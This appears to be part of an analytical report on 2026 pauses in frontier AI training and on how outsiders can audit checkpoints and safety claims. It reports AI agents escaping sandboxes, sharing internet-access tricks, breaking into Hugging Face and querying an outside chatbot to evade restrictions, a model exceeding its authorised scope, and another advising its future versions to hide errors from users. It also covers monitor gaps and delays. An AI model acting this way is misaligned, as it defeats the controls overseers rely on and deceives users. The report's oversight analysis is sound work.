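OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI says it used that time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring to more runs.

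OpenAI explained its decision slightly differently in August and September. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. On 1 September, it wrote that it had paused certain training after the incident to harden its training infrastructure. The September explanation better fits the work OpenAI did.

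Most of the evidence behind this pause was about the system around the models. The sandbox had failed, and the monitors hadn't covered every run. OpenAI lists the improvements it made during the two weeks but doesn't name a test that the models had to pass before training resumed.

### Astra and the largest run

A capability finding prompted the next pause. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that, based on expert assessments and a few days of evaluations, it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this could be the first time a frontier developer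 had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

OpenAI acted before it was sure, which is necessary for a capability threshold to prevent anything. The pause was only partial, because some Astra training and evaluation already met the new requirements and continued. On 18 August, a significant number of other workloads were still on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first.

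OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold by then. OpenAI said it would first do smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the model behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. No other August decision came as close to depending on the model's behaviour alone. But OpenAI said it restarted the run on 28 August because the new safety and security requirements were in place, and it didn't say what the smaller runs had shown. The hold had lasted more than two weeks, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

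That same day, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Readers therefore learned of the danger and the company's response to it from the same post, 25 days after the first warning.

### The stop after 20 September

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions by sending questions to an outside chatbot. Its task was an ordinary search for information about the author of a blog post. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that after getting one answer, the agent sent 18 more questions, four of them about ways to get further access to the web. The known harm was negligible compared with the July break-in.

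The monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's admission that there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

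OpenAI had already set a 30-minute deadline in August for ruling out a false alarm. If this alert was serious enough for the rule to apply, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. The rule named an action and a time limit, but people were still unsure whether to follow it. The Indian Express reports that nine days after the incident, OpenAI recommended alerts that pause a run automatically, which would mean staff no longer had to make that decision.

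OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model had no live internet access. When that assumption failed, OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The failure was evidence about the system around the model, because a gap in the network controls would have been there whichever model was training. OpenAI would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and running further test attacks on the system.

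The incident was also evidence about the model. OpenAI classes getting around restrictions as misalignment, and it decided not to train the model any further, even though the training rewards were already penalising such behaviour as intended. This was more cautious than fixing the network and continuing to train. If a model keeps doing something that training penalises, it is doubtful that more of the same training would stop it.

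OpenAI stopped one run first and the others later, so the wider pause was probably shorter than the usual figure of 11 days, which is exactly the time from the incident to the restart. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report, says training and evaluation resumed on 1 October after a safety investigation and upgrades.

Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that the models no longer had internet access when training resumed. After July, OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI's red-teaming agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened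 virtual machines and communication between tasks that were meant to be isolated among the agents' other findings. OpenAI plans to keep the internet blocked until it judges its safeguards adequate.

### A shelved release

On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI was shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This was easy to confuse with the training stop the company had announced only days earlier. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, an NPR interview, the presenter said OpenAI was delaying its latest model and pausing that same model's training.

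The decisions to stop training and to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra were made separately, on different evidence. Training was stopped after an escape. The model's release was held back after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. On 18 November, OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

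This is the clearest case of 2026 in which a developer acted on evidence about a model's propensity, in this case by stopping a release. The reports give no figures, so it isn't clear whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra or only failed to meet a higher standard.

### Anthropic's two pauses

In August, Anthropic argued against pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports its position that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as its safeguards held.

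Then, on 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The two positions are compatible, because a developer can stop using some environments while the model continues to train on others. The three break-ins that Anthropic had found in its logs in July probably triggered the pause, given the timing and that it also stopped hacking evaluations.

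In the second case, Amodei announced in an essay published on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He says Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and mainly wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He also says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay, which distinguishes this case from the first.

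Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that the delay could run past January if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress. Anthropic therefore sets the standard for starting and judges whether it has met it, as OpenAI does for its restarts. One advantage of delaying before training starts is that there are no new weights to steal yet. If Anthropic improved security halfway through a run, the earlier checkpoints would be exposed in the meantime.

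### What the triggers have in common

| Case | Trigger | Evidence about | What stopped | How long | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Break-in at Hugging Face | Mainly the system | Frontier models running code or using tools that could reach the internet | Varied by workload | Tighter controls on each workload |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning | The same break-in, with the Astra finding adding urgency | Mainly the system | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
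| OpenAI, Astra work from 7 August | Possible Critical hacking ability | The model's capability | Astra work below the new security standard | Varied by workload | Meeting the standard |
| OpenAI, largest run | The break-in and the Astra finding | Both | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | More than two weeks, to 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic, summer | Probably break-ins during evaluations | Probably both | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | – |
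| OpenAI, after 20 September | An agent in training reached the internet | The system, and the model involved | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Reported as 11 days | Closing the gap and further red-teaming. The model involved stays stopped |
| Anthropic, November | A decision to require higher standards | Readiness of security and alignment | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Enough progress, in Anthropic's judgement |
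| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra (a release, not training) | Internal alignment tests | The model's propensity | Public release | Still held back on 18 November | – |

None of these accounts describes a pause triggered by a numerical decline from one checkpoint to the next. The companies stopped training after incidents and a capability finding, or because their security wasn't ready. OpenAI may well use numbers internally, since it said on 1 September that it had strengthened its alignment "thresholds". But it gave no values and didn't say that a model had failed to meet a threshold.

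So a rule like the hypothetical one in the previous section has no public track record. Nobody outside the companies can say how often it would have stopped a frontier run or how many of those stops would have been false alarms. A developer adopting such a rule should expect to adjust it, though the lack of a record isn't evidence that such rules fail.

The cases also show why a numerical rule couldn't be the only trigger. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Under a rule that compared the two models on this test, training would have continued, even though OpenAI was holding back work on Astra because the model had become so much better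 at hacking.

Numbers could be particularly useful for deciding when to restart training, because "further red-teaming" doesn't specify how much is enough. Suppose the newest checkpoint tries to escape the sandbox 1,000 times and always fails. By the 3/n rule, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If it then attempted an escape in 0.1% of a million tasks, the expected number of escapes would be up to three. If a developer published such a figure, others could at least see what risk it had accepted.

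### What a checkpoint rule might have caught

The published accounts contain no scores for individual checkpoints, so everything here is inference.

A regression rule would have helped in the Hugging Face incident only with the right test, and OpenAI created the test that measured the 56% rate after the break-in. If that test had existed earlier and a model's rate had risen from 20% to 56% during training, even 100 runs per checkpoint would have made the change obvious (z ≈ 5). But if the rate had been near 56% from the start, a regression rule would have passed every checkpoint, and only an absolute ceiling would have stopped the run.

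A rule triggered by a single event would probably have worked sooner. According to OpenAI's account of the incident, agents had found ways to reach the internet and shared them on an improvised message board. By 4 July they had caused an outage in an internal service. The next day, staff opened a security incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations then resumed. The attack on Hugging Face began about a week later. If a rule had required a written explanation and a passed containment test before any restart once agents reached the internet, the evaluations would probably still have been off when the attack began. The rule would have had to cover evaluations as well as training. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

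Mowshowitz describes a longer failure in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He says that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was effectively a shared message board, and that the company noticed only after the hack. A checkpoint test that ran one agent at a time in a sealed simulation would have missed this, because the board existed only on the real infrastructure.

OpenAI has tested part of the question by replaying the recorded activity through its newer monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even with a delay of two and a half hours, as in September, staff would have had over 27 hours left before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after studying this incident, so the next one may be harder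 to detect.

A behavioural checkpoint rule would probably not have caught the September escape. Training was already penalising this kind of behaviour, so its measured rate may have been falling when the agent got out. Having each new checkpoint attack its own containment would have been more useful. OpenAI's red-teaming agents later found so many holes that an earlier, larger attack would have had a good chance of finding at least one.

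Astra's hacking ability probably didn't appear in the last few days before 7 August. Regular capability tests on its checkpoints might have detected earlier that it was approaching Critical, although the early scores might have been ambiguous. A checkpoint rule wouldn't have applied to Anthropic's November delay, because pretraining hadn't begun.

GPT-6.1 Astra seems the most promising case. If its tendency to exceed its scope grew during training, a comparison with GPT-6 Astra at each checkpoint could have revealed the problem before OpenAI finished a model it couldn't release. OpenAI might then have lost a few weeks of training instead of a whole release.

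### Stated reasons and doubts

The companies say they slowed down because their safeguards needed to catch up with their models. OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards was very costly and greatly delayed its research. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Some readers doubt the motives for the pauses. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have moved its computing power to post-training them anyway. Others replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers to safety work, and that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. The Next Web noted in August that both companies were heading for stock market listings. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in an offering that raised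 $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later.

The timing doesn't settle much, because a reputation for caution may appeal to some investors, but a delayed product also costs them money. Smaller AI companies suspect that the largest ones want rules that would keep everyone else behind. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told WBOI that it is reasonable to be sceptical of the chief executives, but that the specific proposals would fall mainly on the biggest developers.

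Self-assessment is a more serious problem than motive, because a sincere company can still misjudge its own safeguards. In late August, OpenAI judged its training environment secure enough to restart its largest run, and an agent escaped from a training run the following month. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. Toner says there is no settled science for developing these systems safely, so each company weighs conflicting evidence in its own way.

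The commenter's question about Anthropic could be settled from the company's records, which would show whether it had booked computing power for a November pretraining run and, if so, what it used that power for instead.

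## Letting outsiders check the measurements

An auditor with access to those records could answer that question quickly. Safety measurements are harder to check because an outsider usually has to run the model, which only the developer has.

### What an outsider needs

To confirm a claim about the model alone, an outsider needs the release version with its classifiers off, and a helpful-only version if the claim is about capability. METR (2026) had close to this level of access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. These conditions make the post weaker as independent evidence, even if OpenAI's staff changed nothing.

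To check a claim about the full system, outsiders need to test the model with its safeguards, exactly as customers will get it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case where they couldn't. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that, in its own external red-teaming, the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI couldn't properly test that final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

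To confirm a change between checkpoints, the outsider needs both checkpoints, the test code and the raw results for each scenario. Totals aren't enough, because they don't show whether the two checkpoints failed on the same prompts. The code should include the grader and its instructions, so that the outsider can check them too. Some outsiders have already made such comparisons. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July test of GPT-5.6 Sol against recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. The test found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming.

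Outsiders who test a model without its safeguards also become responsible for containing it. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended limits of a test. This is a good reason to have assessors work inside the developer's secure environment, though this arrangement gives the developer more control over what they see.

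### Hashes

Wang's proposed waiting period relies on hashes, short strings that identify exact files. A standard program reads the whole file and calculates a string of fixed length, 64 characters with the common SHA-256 method. Anyone who runs the program on the same file gets the same hash. If a single weight changes, the hash is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, so a developer can share it without exposing them.

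Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint on 1 March and sends its hash to an auditor that day. In May, a tester receives a file that the developer says is the March checkpoint. The auditor calculates the file's hash. If it matches the hash sent in March, the developer can't have swapped in a version that it improved in April.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the file came from the training run, because the developer could have filed the hash of a well-behaved decoy. An auditor can check the file's origin by repeating a short stretch of training from the previous checkpoint, using the recorded data, and seeing whether the weights end up close to those in the file. The two sets of weights may not match exactly, because calculations spread over many chips can vary slightly.

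The developer could also file only the checkpoints that look good. To make this harder, each entry can include the training step and the hash of the previous entry. Nobody can then remove an entry without changing all the ones after it, and if the rule requires a checkpoint every 500 steps, a gap will be obvious. The auditor should choose which checkpoints to test. If 3 of 64 checkpoints are bad and the auditor picks 10 at random, there is a 40% chance of picking at least one bad one. A lasting decline would affect more checkpoints and so be easier to find.

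Many testers never hold the file. They send prompts to the developer's server, so they can't see which weights produced the answers. One solution is a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that an enclave keeps data private and prevents the provider from substituting different code. If the developer and the tester agree beforehand on the code the enclave will run, the developer never sees the test questions and the tester never sees the weights. One such evaluation, with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used a private set of prompts. The agreed code could also calculate the hash of the weights it loads, which would connect the test results to the filed checkpoint.

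### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. An embedded assessor works inside the company for a time. According to the passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can get access to model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, and can talk with researchers. Each group gets only the access that it and OpenAI agree its evaluation needs.

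| Assessor | What it examines | Access to models | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, and training checkpoints | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Relevant checkpoints from that run, with records of its tasks and monitoring | One run, with a second assessment of the monitors still under discussion |
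| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with raw reasoning | No published results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's assessment comes closest to checking a claim about checkpoints. METR can sample several checkpoints from the same run and choose what to look for. If a bad behavior increased during training, METR could find out roughly when, without relying on scores that OpenAI selected.

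Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish what OpenAI granted and refused. It has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

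A checkpoint from a run in progress is normally internal-only, so the ban on publishing results about internal-only models normally covers it. If Transluce found that a checkpoint was less safe than the last one, the committee would learn of it but the public wouldn't. The two parties intend to follow the pilot with about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, including work on how test results affect release decisions.

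Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. According to its announcement, quoted in thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish information learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can say so.

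Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. OpenAI wants it to help monitor and debug training runs, and Goodfire will publish some findings as it goes. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is a weaker check on OpenAI's claims than the other three arrangements.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will assess whether the evidence supports four claims about *subversion*, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or on later models:

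1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about training concerns what produced the model's behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says that Apollo will be able to query intermediate checkpoints and see training runs with their rewards and any available reasoning. As an example of what to look for, it reports that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. With this access, an assessor could look for the checkpoint where such a habit first appeared and see whether the grader had been rewarding it.

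The claim about tests and red-teaming is also about the model, specifically its propensity. As usual, the evidence for it is weaker because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

The claim about internal use is mixed because it describes what the models did but relies largely on evidence from OpenAI's monitors, which can miss attempts. The last claim is mainly about those monitors, which are external safeguards, but the monitors also depend on how openly the model reasons.

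The claim about internal use therefore depends on the one about detection. Suppose the monitors raise no flags in *n* independent sessions and catch a share *d* of attempts. The true attempt rate could still be as high as about

3 ÷ (n × d)

With 30,000 sessions and perfect monitors, the limit is 1 in 10,000. If the monitors catch only a fifth of attempts, it rises to 1 in 2,000. Apollo will cover both claims in its second report, which makes sense because readers can't interpret one without the other.

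### The promise of employee-level access

Anthropic pledged in September to host embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, an Italian news report, says the idea came from Anthropic but that OpenAI seems to be the first to act on it. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exchange in which Anthropic tested OpenAI's public models with some external safeguards disabled, while OpenAI tested Anthropic's. Each company got an outside opinion, but from a competitor and without embedded staff.

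OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably deter an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly.

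According to Mowshowitz, three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have a dispute with OpenAI, but they know how it handles outside reviewers. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Lack of time also limits outside checks, because access to raw logs is much less useful if nobody has time to read them. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and one investigator said the agents' output was often wrong and overconfident.

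OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. It also says it has to balance access against security and confidentiality, which is reasonable when the material includes the weights of a model that is very good at hacking.

The point about standards is less convincing, because outsiders had already published several proposals. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asked for full editorial control and no payment that depends on the findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly. METR published its own plan in October, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is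 narrower.

For checking a specific claim about a model or checkpoint, the agreements give outsiders much of what they need, including checkpoints, raw reasoning and training records. They help much less with finding out what OpenAI hasn't disclosed, because OpenAI has a say in which models, documents and people the assessors see. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security hole, but for a safety regression the assessor should report the results from both before and after the fix.

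### How to read a system card

Most readers will never have any of this access and have to rely on the developer's system card. Six questions help with almost any result in one:

1. Which configuration did the developer test, including its instructions, tools and amount of thinking?
2. Which checkpoint was it, the released one or an earlier one?
3. Were the external safeguards on or off?
4. How many runs were there, and how many different scenarios?
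5. Which older version is the comparison, and did it take the same test?
6. What did the developer leave out?

For a capability result, readers should also look for how hard the testers tried, which OpenAI thinks evaluation reports should state.

Anthropic's September card reports a drop in harmless responses for Fable 5.1, which is a good example to practise on. Through the API with no system prompt, the rate fell from 96.94% to 94.67%.

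The configuration differs from the one people use on claude.ai, where the two models scored almost the same. The checkpoint is presumably the released one, but a product name can't prove that the way a filed hash could. The production classifiers were off, so the decline is probably in the model itself.

The violation rate rose from 3.06% to 5.33%, an increase of about three-quarters. Detecting a rise of that size with 80% power takes about 1,200 independent requests per model. With only 300 per model, z would be about 1.4, so chance could plausibly explain the rise. The comparison looks fair because both figures come from the September version of the test.

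An overall percentage leaves out how serious the violations were, which subjects they concerned, and how often the model refused harmless requests. If Fable 5.1 refuses fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did in the same configuration, Anthropic may have accepted some extra violations to make the model more useful, but if it refuses just as many, the extra violations brought no such benefit.
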